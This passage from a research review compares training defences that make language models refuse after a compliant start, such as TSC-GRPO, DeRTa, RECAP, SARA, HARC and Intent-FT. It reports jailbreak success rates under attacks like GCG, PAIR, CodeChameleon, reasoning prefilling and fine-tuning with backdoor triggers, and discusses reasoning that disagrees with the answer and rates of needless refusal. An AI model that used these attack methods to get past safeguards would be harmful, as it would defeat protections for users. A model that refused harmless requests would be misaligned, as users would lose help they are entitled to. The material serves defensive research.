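| GCG | 47.84 / – / 18.62 | 73.86 / 25.02 / 17.94 | 43.48 / 3.42 / 1.35 | 23.85 / 1.35 / 0.00 |
| AutoDAN | 51.02 / – / 15.56 | 72.88 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 27.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 18.50 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 31.35 / – / 18.17 | 80.48 / 30.48 / 4.63 | 47.21 / 10.05 / 2.58 | 24.71 / 14.59 / 4.47 |
| CodeChameleon | 80.16 / – / 25.51 | 96.44 / 70.71 / 24.48 | 93.27 / 35.58 / 26.32 | 74.62 / 37.44 / 25.37 |
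| PAIR | 24.17 / – / 12.46 | 28.57 / 22.45 / 17.28 | 36.73 / 22.45 / 16.45 | 29.25 / 19.39 / 14.48 |
| DeepInception | 8.42 / – / 6.47 | 86.60 / 32.69 / 24.49 | 88.65 / 0.71 / 0.00 | 72.60 / 6.54 / 0.71 |
| Prefilling | 27.1 / – / 0.00 | 51.24 / 0.26 / 0.00 | 25.62 / 1.86 / 0.00 | 11.35 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| ICA | 0.00 / – / 0.00 | 49.62 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 8.72 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.73 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

Zhou and colleagues list PSR's results on Llama-3.1 as 10.05% for ReNeLLM and 35.58% for CodeChameleon, but these are Phan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B. The table uses the original Llama-3.1 figures instead, which make TSC-GRPO's advantage over PSR considerably larger.

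Prefilling no longer succeeded on any of the four models. If Zhou and colleagues tried each AdvBench request once, zero successes in 520 attempts means the true success rate for similar requests is probably below about 0.6%. But PSR had already reduced prefilling's success rate to 0.26%, 1.86% and 0% on the three models where they compared it, so the two defences are hard to tell apart on this test. On Llama-3.1, the difference is one or two requests.

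The attacks that disguise the request are more informative. TSC-GRPO reduced ReNeLLM's success rate to below 5% on three models, although its training data contained no nested scenarios. This is the best evidence that the training generalises beyond prefixes and suffixes. PAIR's success rate fell much less, to between 12% and 17%, and DeepInception still succeeded on about a quarter of requests to Llama-3.1.

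After training, CodeChameleon also succeeded about a quarter of the time on every model. The rates were within two percentage points of each other, although they had ranged from 74.62% to 96.44% before training. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the rates converged. The remaining successes may come from models failing to recognise harmful requests, since Chua and colleagues found that another attack using code made harmful prompts look harmless in the hidden states.

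A filter on the user's prompt can do better against this attack. In Phan and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-14B, two such filters, PromptGuard and PSA Detector, each cut CodeChameleon's success rate to 0%. But PSA Detector barely affected GCG and left DeepInception at 64.04%, so it can't replace a general defence.

### What self-reflection does differently

PSR leaves the model's weights alone. While the model is writing, PSR pauses every 32 tokens and asks it whether the text so far is harmful. It compares the model's probabilities for two possible next words and raises a flag if

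$$p(\text{harmful}\mid\text{text so far})>p(\text{harmless}\mid\text{text so far})$$

It then returns to the last checkpoint that passed and generates a new continuation or gives a safe fallback answer. The PSR results in the table are for up to eight checks per answer. With no limit on checks, PSR reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-3.1 to 15.77%, slightly better than TSC-GRPO's 17.94%. TSC-GRPO still did at least as well on the other attacks that both papers report.

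The checks make the model slower to answer. In Phan and colleagues' test with ten prefilled tokens, Llama-3.1 with a single check had an ASR of 10% and took 4,822 seconds to answer a set of harmless summarisation prompts. They also trained a small network to predict how many checks each prompt needs, which lowered the ASR to 8% and the time to 4,000 seconds. TSC-GRPO does all its extra computation in training, so it doesn't slow the model's answers.

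The two defences also suit different threats. A company that serves a model can run PSR on every answer, but somebody who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. TSC-GRPO changes the model's weights, so it still applies when the attacker controls how the answer begins. A company could use both, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test them together.

### How comparable the figures are

Zhou and colleagues ran the other defences themselves only for prefilling. They copied the remaining baseline figures from earlier papers, so those comparisons also depend on differences in the attack settings and in the judge used to classify answers as harmful. They don't name their own judge. They also give no error bars for these results, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

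The test set-up can change ASR considerably, even when no defence is used. Undefended Llama-2 has an ASR of 47.84% under GCG on AdvBench in the table, but Qi and colleagues measured 65.6% with the same model and benchmark, almost 18 points higher.

Qi and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on recovery examples to reduce GCG's success rate on AdvBench to 19.0%, almost the same as TSC-GRPO's 18.62% and from a higher starting point. Zhou and colleagues cite this work but don't include the recovery-trained model in their main comparison. If the simpler method did as well under identical conditions, the probe and the reinforcement learning would be hard to justify.

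The results for Qwen2.5-14B have a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues compare TSC-GRPO with ShieldGemma and PSA Detector, but not with NemoGuard, which they include only for Llama-3.1. In Phan and colleagues' tests, ShieldGemma was one of the weaker filters, while NemoGuard reduced GCG's success rate on the 14B model to 0.58% and DeepInception's to 0.96%. TSC-GRPO's figures are 0% and 0.71%, so its lead over NemoGuard on those attacks would have been very small.

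GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all adjust their prompts to the model under attack, but Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they repeated these searches on the trained models or reused prompts that had worked on the original models. If they reused prompts, a low ASR would show only that the old attacks had stopped working. Even a fresh search would be an easier test than an attack designed specifically against this defence.

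### What the ablations isolate

Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation on three of the models, varying the weight $\lambda$ of the uniformity loss, the weight $\alpha$ of the probe's reward and the similarity threshold $\tau$ to see how each affected the ASR under GCG on AdvBench. The threshold worked best at 0.2, in the middle of the range, as one would expect if a low threshold penalises refusals and a high one lets harmful tokens through.

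The defence was much weaker at $\alpha=0$, so the probe's reward contributes something. But the probe may not need to be insensitive to wording and answer openings. Zhou and colleagues didn't try replacing it with an ordinary classifier trained to detect harmful text, which might have worked as well.

They also trained the probe on different combinations of views and tested the resulting defences on Llama-2. Using all the views worked best, and leaving out those with optimised suffixes and partial harmful answers made the defence considerably worse. The test attack was again GCG, so it is not surprising that the suffix views helped. Testing with PAIR or CodeChameleon would have been more informative, because none of the views resemble those attacks.

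These experiments used the same attack and benchmark as the main GCG tests, and Zhou and colleagues don't mention a separate set of requests for choosing the settings. If they chose the final settings from these experiments, the GCG figures are probably a little too favourable. The results for the other attacks should be less affected, although those tests also used the AdvBench requests.

None of the experiments on the trained models measures intent pinning directly. Zhou and colleagues could have repeated their decay experiment after training to see whether the signal of harmful intent persisted after a compliant opening. Without that test, the low ASRs show that behaviour changed but not that the signal became steadier.

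### Resistance to fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues also applied three fine-tuning attacks from earlier work to the trained Llama-2. One trains the model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Identity shifting trains it to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. Backdoor poisoning trains it to give harmful answers only when the request contains a trigger phrase. They compared their results with those of constrained fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues' method of protecting the first few tokens.

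The table below also includes the model that Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples. The figures are ASRs after the attack, and those for backdoor poisoning are with the trigger present.

| Attack | Original model, ordinary fine-tuning | Original model, constrained fine-tuning | Recovery-trained model, ordinary fine-tuning | TSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 55.2% | 1.8% |
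| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoor poisoning | 90.9% | 10.9% | 80.0% | 6.5% |

The recovery-trained model is the closer comparison to TSC-GRPO, because it also had extra safety training before the attack, and it held up far worse than TSC-GRPO apparently does. Constrained fine-tuning is only a loose comparison, because it changes the attacker's training procedure, while TSC-GRPO changes the model beforehand.

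That makes the results in the TSC-GRPO column surprising. TSC-GRPO doesn't restrict how far later training can move the weights, and Zhou and colleagues give no specific reason why a model that has learned to refuse should be so hard to retrain. The result could be real, but judging it would require more detail about how they carried out the attacks.

Qi and colleagues found that training details can greatly affect how often these attacks succeed. They trained for 25 passes through each attack dataset. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps cut the success rate of identity shifting on the original model from 79.5% to 44.8% with no other defence, and from 69.6% to 8.1% with constrained fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues say they followed Qi and colleagues' protocols, but they don't report the learning rate or number of passes, or say whether they used ordinary fine-tuning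 on their own model.

Zhou and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from tests on HEx-PHI, which also supplied the harmful requests for TSC-GRPO's training. If they followed the protocol and tested TSC-GRPO on HEx-PHI, the model had probably practised refusing some of the test requests. If they used a different test set, their results aren't directly comparable with the copied figures.

### Usefulness and over-refusal

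TSC-GRPO had little effect on scores on the four benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used to check general ability. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Each table cell gives the scores before and after training.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.3 → 32.1 | 7.9 → 8.3 | 16.5 → 18.8 | 40.8 → 39.7 |
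| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 → 86.1 | 72.6 → 71.7 | 72.8 → 76.5 | 54.5 → 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 → 92.7 | 84.8 → 86.8 | 79.2 → 81.4 | 64.7 → 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.8 → 93.2 | 83.5 → 84.3 | 82.0 → 83.3 | 68.9 → 67.4 |

The largest fall was 1.6 points, for Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K. MBPP scores rose for all four models, by 1.3 to 3.7 points, while TruthfulQA scores fell slightly for three. Many of these changes may be noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even its largest change, 2 points, is about three problems.

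The scores support the reading that Zhou and colleagues penalised only the harmful requests. Multi-step solutions to mathematics problems did not suffer, as they probably would have if the probe's penalty had also applied to harmless requests.

However, none of these benchmarks measures over-refusal. A model can solve arithmetic problems and write code as well as before but refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. The omission is serious because extra caution could account for part of the improvement against every attack in the main table. Nguyen and colleagues' ORPO-trained Gemma, for example, had a very low ASR but often refused needlessly. XSTest would have been an easy way to check for this.

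It is also uncertain how far the results apply to current systems. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, have at most 14 billion parameters, and don't write out a chain of thought before answering. Nobody appears to have published code for TSC-GRPO, a later version of the work or an independent replication. Anyone repeating the tests would have to guess several settings that Zhou and colleagues leave out, such as the group size.

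## Other training that makes a model refuse after a compliant start

Four other methods, like TSC-GRPO, train models to refuse after a compliant start, but they don't use an intent probe. DeRTa trains on the words of a refusal, RECAP rewards a safe final answer, SARA rewards safe reasoning as well, and HARC trains the hidden states directly.

### DeRTa: a refusal at every position

In safety training data, refusal words such as "sorry" nearly always come at the start of an answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, call this refusal position bias and find the same pattern in trained models. Given 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 478 answers with a refusal word in the first five tokens and only 2 with one later.

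They argue that, besides lacking practice at refusing later, a model that decides this early may not yet have the information it needs. In CodeAttack, for example, the harmful request appears only as the model fills in a piece of code.

Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), uses a harmful request $q$, a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $\hat r$. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r\mid q,\hat r_{<k})\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log P_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})\Big]$$

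The first term closely resembles the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. The second term, reinforced transition optimization (RTO), trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. Despite the name, it involves no reinforcement learning. With a harmful answer of 200 tokens, the model practises switching to a refusal once under the first term and 200 times under RTO. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

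RTO trains the model to predict "sorry" even where the answer so far is harmless. The first few words of a harmful answer often are, so the model has to use the request to predict the refusal there. DeRTa therefore trains the model to act on intent early in the answer, without measuring intent. Later in the answer, the model could rely on the harmful text instead.

Yuan and colleagues trained models on 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails and 60,000 ordinary instructions. They tested the models with six attacks on up to 200 harmful questions and judged the answers by hand. One attack, their own CompletingAttack, presents the request as text to continue instead of a question from a user. The table gives ASRs for the base version of Llama-3-70B after different kinds of training, with averages over all six attacks.

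| Safety training | CodeAttack | PAIR | CompletingAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| Harmful openings only | 88.0% | 78.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| RTO only | 28.0% | 36.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| Both (DeRTa) | 21.5% | 24.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Training on harmful openings helped greatly with CompletingAttack but not with CodeAttack or PAIR, while RTO helped with all three. DPO also trains on both safe and harmful answers, but CodeAttack still succeeded 87.5% of the time against it. RTO's benefit therefore probably comes from practising the switch to refusal at every position, not just from having harmful answers in the training data.

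A late refusal is of limited use if the model has already given half the instructions. When Yuan and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any harmful step, the average ASR rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so in most cases the model had stopped in time. They also prefilled an apology followed by an offer to comply, and the model stayed safe on every query. However, the six attacks didn't include ordinary compliant prefilling, and CompletingAttack is only a rough substitute for it.

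DeRTa only slightly lowered the average score on three helpfulness tests, from 81.9 to 81.4. Applying it to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which already had safety training, cut the average attack success rate from 34.9% to 2.2% but lowered helpfulness by about 2 points.

The larger drawback was over-refusal. On XSTest, the base model with ordinary safety training refused 18.8% of the harmless prompts, and the DeRTa model refused 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered this to 18.0% and raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. But the test used the remaining XSTest prompts, which closely resemble the added ones, so the improvement may be smaller on other harmless requests.

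### RECAP: misleading reasoning in both directions

An attacker can prefill a reasoning model's chain of thought instead of its answer. To measure the effect, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, had models continue one another's reasoning. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 the first 200 words of reasoning from a weakly aligned 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. The larger model's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

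Better reasoning had the opposite effect. A 7B model's share of safe answers rose from 35.9% to 63.6% when it continued the 32B model's reasoning. These models also tend to follow the reasoning they start from on mathematics problems, where good openings raised accuracy and poor ones usually lowered it.

RECAP, which Peng and colleagues first released in October 2025, trains a model to break away from misleading prefilled reasoning. For each harmful request, they sampled five pieces of reasoning from a weakly aligned 7B model and used Llama Guard to pick an unsafe one. For harmless requests, they trained a copy of the same model to be over-cautious and used its reasoning for refusing. Half of the safety and over-refusal prompts get one of these prefills, 500 words long by default, and the rest start normally.

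The model then writes 16 continuations for each prompt. Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and updates the model only on the tokens after the prefill. The reward depends only on the final answer:

- For harmful requests, it is the safety score from Granite Guardian, a classifier from IBM.
- For harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives 1 for a helpful answer, 0 for a refusal and 0.5 for an unclear case.
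- For mathematics problems, which never have prefills, it depends on whether the answer is correct.

A classifier that reads the final answer avoids the conflict in TSC-GRPO between ignoring style and detecting a refusal, because it only has to tell a refusal from harmful instructions. DAPO also discards a group if every answer in it scores zero or every answer scores well, which should make it less likely to magnify trivial differences between equally good refusals.

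### Why the harmless half matters

If only harmful requests came with prefills, the model could earn a full reward by refusing whenever its reasoning began in an unusual way. TSC-GRPO does not prevent this shortcut. RECAP also uses prefills with some harmless requests and gives no reward for refusing them, so the model has to base its decision on the request itself.

The two kinds of prefill leave another shortcut. The model could get every prefilled example right by doing the opposite of whatever the opening proposes. The half of the examples without prefills counters this, because in those the model writes its own opening and loses reward if it overturns a good one. Testing the trained model on openings that are already correct would show whether any of this habit remains.

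In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues prefilled only harmful prompts and varied the share that had a prefill. As the share rose, helpfulness on harmless prompts fell, which supports adding misleading openings to harmless requests too. Safety first improved and then declined. When every harmful prompt had a prefill, the model didn't learn to begin safe reasoning by itself.

The source of the prefill also mattered. A model trained with safe reasoning as the prefill for harmful prompts was less safe than one trained without any prefills. It could earn the reward just by continuing the prefill, so it got no practice at correcting a mistake.

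### What RECAP achieved

The most useful comparison is between RECAP and DAPO trained on the same prompts and rewards but without prefills. Each cell below gives percentages for the original model, DAPO and RECAP, in that order. Fortress is a set of expert-written adversarial prompts with a matching set of harmless ones.

| Test | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 57.8 / 96.8 / 99.7 | 68.7 / 99.0 / 99.0 |
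| Safe answers, StrongREJECT with prefilled reasoning | 45.1 / 79.2 / 98.7 | 49.2 / 80.5 / 98.1 |
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 24.4 / 72.9 / 88.8 | 34.4 / 77.6 / 91.7 |
| Safe answers, Fortress | 60.8 / 68.9 / 86.8 | 57.9 / 67.9 / 80.2 |
| Helpful answers, XSTest | 90.4 / 78.0 / 91.9 | 96.0 / 96.8 / 96.8 |
| Helpful answers, harmless Fortress prompts | 90.0 / 82.8 / 91.8 | 95.0 / 95.0 / 97.6 |
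| Correct answers, MATH500 | 81.0 / 82.2 / 83.6 | 86.4 / 88.8 / 90.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning without any prefills already prevented many of the failures caused by prefilled reasoning. Adding prefills to the training removed most of the remaining failures. It also improved results on WildJailbreak and Fortress, where the attacker controls only the prompt.

The effect on over-refusal varied between models. The Llama model became noticeably more cautious on harmless prompts when trained without prefills, but not when trained with them. The 14B Qwen model didn't have this problem with either kind of training. The smaller Qwen3-4B behaved like Llama, and its rate of helpful answers on XSTest was 72.1% with DAPO (no prefills) and 91.0% with RECAP (prefills). Mathematical ability didn't decline.

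RECAP also helped against attacks it hadn't covered in training. Under GCG, the Llama model answered safely 88.1% of the time with RECAP, compared with 71.0% with DAPO. The rates were 84.0% and 61.2% under ReNeLLM, and 79% to 85% and 52% to 63% under three versions of CodeAttack. Even with RECAP, these attacks still succeeded on roughly one in eight to one in five requests.

After the model had answered, Peng and colleagues told it to ignore the discussion so far and inserted the misleading reasoning a second time, then a third. The share of safe answers fell from 98.7% to 98.1% and then 97.4%, so unsafe answers to StrongREJECT's 313 requests rose from about 4 to 8. With DAPO, the share of safe answers fell from 79.2% to 69.7%. They used prepared reasoning each time and didn't search for an opening that worked against the trained model.

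In another test, the attacker supplied the entire chain of thought, so the model could only write the answer. Llama trained with RECAP still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time and Qwen 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% when trained with DAPO. This is surprising because RECAP is meant to teach models to correct their reasoning, and here they had no opportunity to do so. The models must have learned, at least in part, to reconsider the request when the answer begins. That protects the answer but gives them little incentive to keep their reasoning safe.

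### SARA: safe answers that follow unsafe reasoning

When training rewards only the final answer, a model that plans an attack in its reasoning and then refuses gets full reward, even though anyone who can read the reasoning may still get the harmful content. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch, and the rarer case of safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer, in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They call both "deceptive safety alignment", which is a strong name because their measurements detect disagreement between the reasoning and the answer, not an intention to deceive.

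They count reasoning as safe if a classifier finds no harm in the whole text, or if, in at least one sentence, the model identifies the request as harmful and refuses or changes course as a result. On StrongREJECT, the reasoning and the answer disagreed for 2.6% of requests to an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and for 33.2% once they prefilled its reasoning.

The measure has to be read together with the safety of the answers, because a model whose reasoning and answers are both harmful still counts as perfectly consistent. The measure is also lenient, since one good sentence makes the reasoning count as safe even if it follows several paragraphs of instructions.

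Their training method, Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment (SARA), keeps RECAP's misleading openings in half of the training examples and changes the reward. For a harmful request, it is

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\Big(1-\frac{k}{N}\Big)+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

Granite Guardian supplies the safety scores $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$, both between 0 and 1. A second judge looks for the first sentence in which the model recognises the harm and acts on it. $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number before that sentence. If no sentence qualifies, $k=N$ and the reasoning gets no reward. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is.

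Suppose the model recognises the harm in the sixth of 20 reasoning sentences, the reasoning scores 0.8 for safety, and the answer scores 1. Then $k=5$ and the reward is $\tfrac12\times0.8\times0.75+\tfrac12=0.8$. If the model never recognises the harm but still refuses in its answer, the reward is 0.5. RECAP would give both answers the same score.

The formula rewards safe reasoning and safe answers separately. It has no term for agreement between them, though they agree when both are safe. It also has a small loophole, because it measures the position of the recognition relative to the total length. Adding 20 sentences after the recognition would raise $1-k/N$ from 0.75 to 0.875 without the model recognising the harm any sooner.

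For comparison, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues retrained RECAP on the same 2,000 prompts. The table gives the original model's, RECAP's and SARA's results on StrongREJECT with prefilled reasoning.

| Measure | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recognises the harm and changes course | 53.4 / 57.8 / 75.1 | 32.9 / 70.9 / 77.0 |
| Safe final answer | 87.9 / 99.4 / 97.4 | 53.7 / 99.0 / 95.9 |
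| Reasoning and answer agree | 66.8 / 70.9 / 85.3 | 74.4 / 80.5 / 84.7 |

SARA made the reasoning safer but the final answers slightly less safe. On the 8B model, about 8 of 313 answers were harmful instead of 2, and on the 14B model, 13 instead of 3. Whether this is a good trade depends on who can read the reasoning, so a provider that hides it may prefer RECAP.

The trade-off may also be avoidable. When the 8B model was rewarded only for the overall safety of its reasoning, one part of the full reward, its answers under prefilling were safe 99.4% of the time, as with RECAP. Its reasoning and answers agreed 84.4% of the time, nearly as often as with the full reward. With the full reward, the model explicitly recognised harm more often, 75.1% of the time compared with 64.2%.

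The 8B model over-refused much less with SARA than with RECAP. On OR-Bench, a set of difficult harmless prompts, it gave helpful answers 91.2% of the time with SARA and 67.0% with RECAP. For the 14B model, RECAP did slightly better, at 99.6% compared with 96.8%. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge barely differed between the two methods.

The prefilling results probably favour both methods somewhat, because Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues generated the openings for training and testing in the same way. The judge used to test for recognition had also supplied part of SARA's reward, so the researchers checked the results with two judges not used in training. SARA's lead over RECAP under prefilling was about as large with each. On H-CoT, an attack on the reasoning that neither method was trained on, the 8B model gave safe answers only 52% of the time with SARA and 50% with RECAP, so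 supervising the reasoning hardly helped there.

Training SARA with misleading openings also made it worse at recognising harm when no reasoning was prefilled. On SafeChain, another set of harmful prompts, the 8B model recognised harm in 72.8% of unprefilled requests when trained with the openings, compared with 89.0% when trained without them. When reasoning was prefilled, training with the openings raised recognition from 62.9% to 75.1%.

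SARA's reward for early recognition resembles intent pinning, but it uses a judge to read the intent from the model's sentences rather than a probe to read it from hidden states. People can inspect those sentences, which makes errors in the reward easier to find. But this works only with models that write out their reasoning, and a model could learn to insert a suitable sentence without relying on it.

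### HARC: training the hidden states

Chua and colleagues found that a model can detect harm without refusing, and that it sometimes detects the harm only after it has begun to answer. HARC, from July 2026, trains the model's harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together, both before and after the answer begins. It uses ordinary fine-tuning, without sampling or rewards, and updates only a small set of added weights.

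For each prompt, it measures the cosine similarity $p_{\text{harm}}$ between the hidden state at the last request token and the harmfulness direction. It does the same with the refusal direction at the last template token to get $p_{\text{ref}}$. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}}=\max(0,\,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

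where $m$ is a margin that both signals should reach. For example, if $m=0.5$ and a harmful prompt has $p_{\text{harm}}=0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}}=-0.1$, the harmfulness term is 0 and the refusal term is 0.6. Training then raises only the refusal signal. HARC applies the same losses to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, with directions fitted to answers.

Neither term depends on the other, although Chua and colleagues describe this as coupling the two directions. The model learns to activate both directions because the training data label the prompt as harmful, so the link between recognition and refusal has to come from the training examples.

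Two further terms shape the output. One trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The other, which has the largest weight, is a KL penalty for diverging from the original model's answers to harmless requests.

As training changes the hidden states, the original directions become less accurate. Every 200 steps, HARC therefore computes new ones from the current model and blends them with the old:

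$$v_{\text{new}}=\text{normalize}\big(0.7\,v_{\text{old}}+0.3\,v_{\text{fresh}}\big)$$

This addresses the drift that could weaken TSC-GRPO's frozen probe if the probe reads hidden states from the model being trained. HARC also reselects its layers each time, favouring those where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most distinct from each other but each is similar in the prompt and the answer.

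### What HARC achieved

Chua and colleagues tested the resulting models on JailbreakBench with PAIR, DeepInception, CodeAttack and PAP, which rewords requests persuasively. Mean ASR fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares HARC with fine-tuning on the same data using only the text of the refusals. CoCoNot is a second test of over-refusal. Each cell gives Llama first and Qwen second.

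| Training | Mean ASR | CodeAttack ASR | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% / 63.2% | 35.0% / 41.7% | 10.9% / 9.1% | 7.4% / 9.4% |
| Refusal text | 15.7% / 25.7% | 45.5% / 50.5% | 23.9% / 33.9% | 27.5% / 40.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% / 13.3% | 29.0% / 34.0% | 3.5% / 2.6% | 8.1% / 4.2% |
| HARC and DPO | 1.5% / 26.0% | 6.0% / 19.0% | 10.0% / 5.7% | 19.5% / 9.4% |

HARC stands out for its low over-refusal. Models trained with it refused fewer harmless prompts than the original models, apart from a slight rise on CoCoNot for Llama, and average scores on five capability benchmarks stayed level. RepBend, another method that trains hidden states, cut Qwen's mean ASR to 1.9% but made it refuse every harmless prompt in both tests. Adding DPO to HARC helped on Llama but raised the mean ASR on Qwen, so the combination isn't reliably better than HARC alone.

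Chua and colleagues say that using the same training data isolates the contribution of the coupling losses. But the version with refusal text alone also lacks the KL penalty, which is designed to preserve normal answers to harmless requests. The penalty could account for much of the improvement in over-refusal, and this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the hidden-state losses.

CodeAttack remained the hardest attack. They suggest that its prompts produce almost no gradient because their hidden states are nearly perpendicular to both directions. This doesn't fit the loss. For a hidden state $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the gradient of their cosine similarity $p$ has length

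$$\|\nabla_h\,p\|=\frac{\sqrt{1-p^2}}{\|h\|}$$

which is largest when the two are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that training on plainly worded harmful requests didn't teach the model to recognise requests disguised as code. If so, adding disguised requests to the training data could help, because the loss would push hard on them.

None of the four attacks involves prefilling, so the tests provide little evidence about adversarial prefixes, especially about how much the answer losses help against them. When Chua and colleagues trained with only the prompt losses or only the answer losses, the mean ASR was about as low as with both, and the main benefit of combining them was less over-refusal. The answer losses should be more useful when an attacker writes the opening, because prefilling leaves the signals in the prompt intact, but this has not been tested.

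HARC is also easy to undo. Someone with access to the weights can remove the protection by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues attribute this to how narrow the change is, which they say is also why the method has little effect on other abilities.

### What each method supervises and what it costs

The methods differ in where they apply the training signal, and this largely determines what they need and where they fail.

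| Method | What training supervises | What it needs | Main weakness in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRTa | The next word at every position | A refusal and a harmful answer for each of 3,000 requests | 64.0% over-refusal on XSTest unless training includes borderline examples |
| RECAP | The final answer | Two sources of misleading reasoning, judges for harmful and harmless requests, and 16 sampled answers per prompt | Reasoning often stays unsafe even when the answer is safe |
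| SARA | The reasoning and the final answer | RECAP's ingredients and a judge that reads each sentence | Slightly more harmful answers than RECAP |
| HARC | Hidden states and refusal text | Access to hidden states, and new directions every 200 steps | Code disguises, and fine-tuning on about 160 examples |
| TSC-GRPO | Hidden states, through a probe, and a general score for the answer | A trained probe, a reward model and groups of sampled answers | Code disguises, with over-refusal unmeasured |

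DeRTa is the simplest to run, because it needs only prepared text and ordinary fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning methods have to generate and score many long answers. Peng and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs for the 8B model and 64 for the 14B model. But this kind of training can take little compute. SARA's runs took only about 5 or 6 GPU hours each on newer H100s, with four answers per prompt and a small set of added weights. HARC avoids sampling, but only someone who can read and train the model's internal states can use it.

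RECAP is the strongest evidence that an intent probe is unnecessary for resisting a bad start. It uses the same basic exercise as TSC-GRPO and reached about 98% safe answers with a text classifier. But its models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to recover than the models in the TSC-GRPO tests had. HARC suggests that supervising hidden states may still be worthwhile for limiting over-refusal, unless the benefit comes mainly from the KL penalty.

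Nobody appears to have compared these signals using the same model, openings and judge, so it is unclear whether the probe adds anything to a classifier's score for the finished answer.

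## Training a model to identify the intent before it answers

A model can also write out the intent of a request before it answers. People can read and check this statement, unlike a probe's output, and training a model to write it doesn't require access to the model's hidden states. If every answer opens with such a statement, the choice between refusing and complying doesn't have to come at the first token, where shallow alignment concentrates it.

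### Intent-FT

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, introduced Intent-FT, which teaches a chat model this habit through supervised fine-tuning. They started with 100 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and the plain request behind each one. A teacher model saw both versions, wrote a short passage deducing the plain request from the disguised one, and then wrote a refusal. For every harmful example they added five harmless ones, in which the teacher described what the user wanted before answering. (For GPT-4.1-mini they added ten, to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation of training data.)

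A pair of tags encloses each statement of intent. When the trained model is in use, the deployer adds the opening tag after every request, and the model continues by stating the intent.

They tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. The suffix search starts from a hand-written template and takes up to 1,000 steps to improve a suffix, while PAIR gets up to 45 attempts at each request. The table shows ASRs before and after training. OpenAI doesn't allow prefilling, so there is no prefilling result for GPT-4.1-mini.

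| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 41% → 3% | 56% → 3% | – |
| Template and suffix search | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 0% |
| PAIR | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% | 98% → 40% |
| DeepInception | 49% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 86% → 0% |

These are large reductions for such a small training set, but the strict threshold makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is. On Qwen, the suffix search had an ASR of 49% and a mean harmfulness score of 7.5, so the answers that didn't count as successes still averaged about 5 out of 10.

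The suffix search may also have been weaker against the trained models. It normally adjusts the suffix to make a compliant opening more probable, which gives it detailed feedback at every step. Intent-FT models always open with a statement of intent, so Yeo and colleagues had the search check the answer for refusal phrases instead. This feedback is much coarser, which could explain some of the fall in ASR.

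### How much the stated intent contributes

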